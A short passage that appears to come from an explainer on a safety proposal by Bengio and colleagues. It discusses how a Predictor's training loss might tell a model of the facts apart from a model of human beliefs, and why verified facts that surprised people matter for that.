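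Nobody can calculate the full posterior and compare the Predictor with it, so a practical loss has to use the records and check whether the Predictor's probabilities are consistent with one another. If a coherent model of well-informed people does as well on those tests as a model of the facts, the loss cannot distinguish them, and the theorem's condition applies again. Bengio and colleagues rely on short descriptions to favour the model of the facts. They acknowledge that they have only partly solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, but argue that their safety result does not need a full solution.

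Verified facts can also distinguish a Predictor that tracks the truth from one that imitates people, but only where people are wrong about those facts. For example, if the data include a proof of a theorem that most mathematicians had believed false, a Predictor that imitates mathematicians would wrongly predict that the theorem is false. The most useful verified facts are therefore the ones that surprised people, and these are rare in the fields where the Predictor would have to rely on human statements alone.
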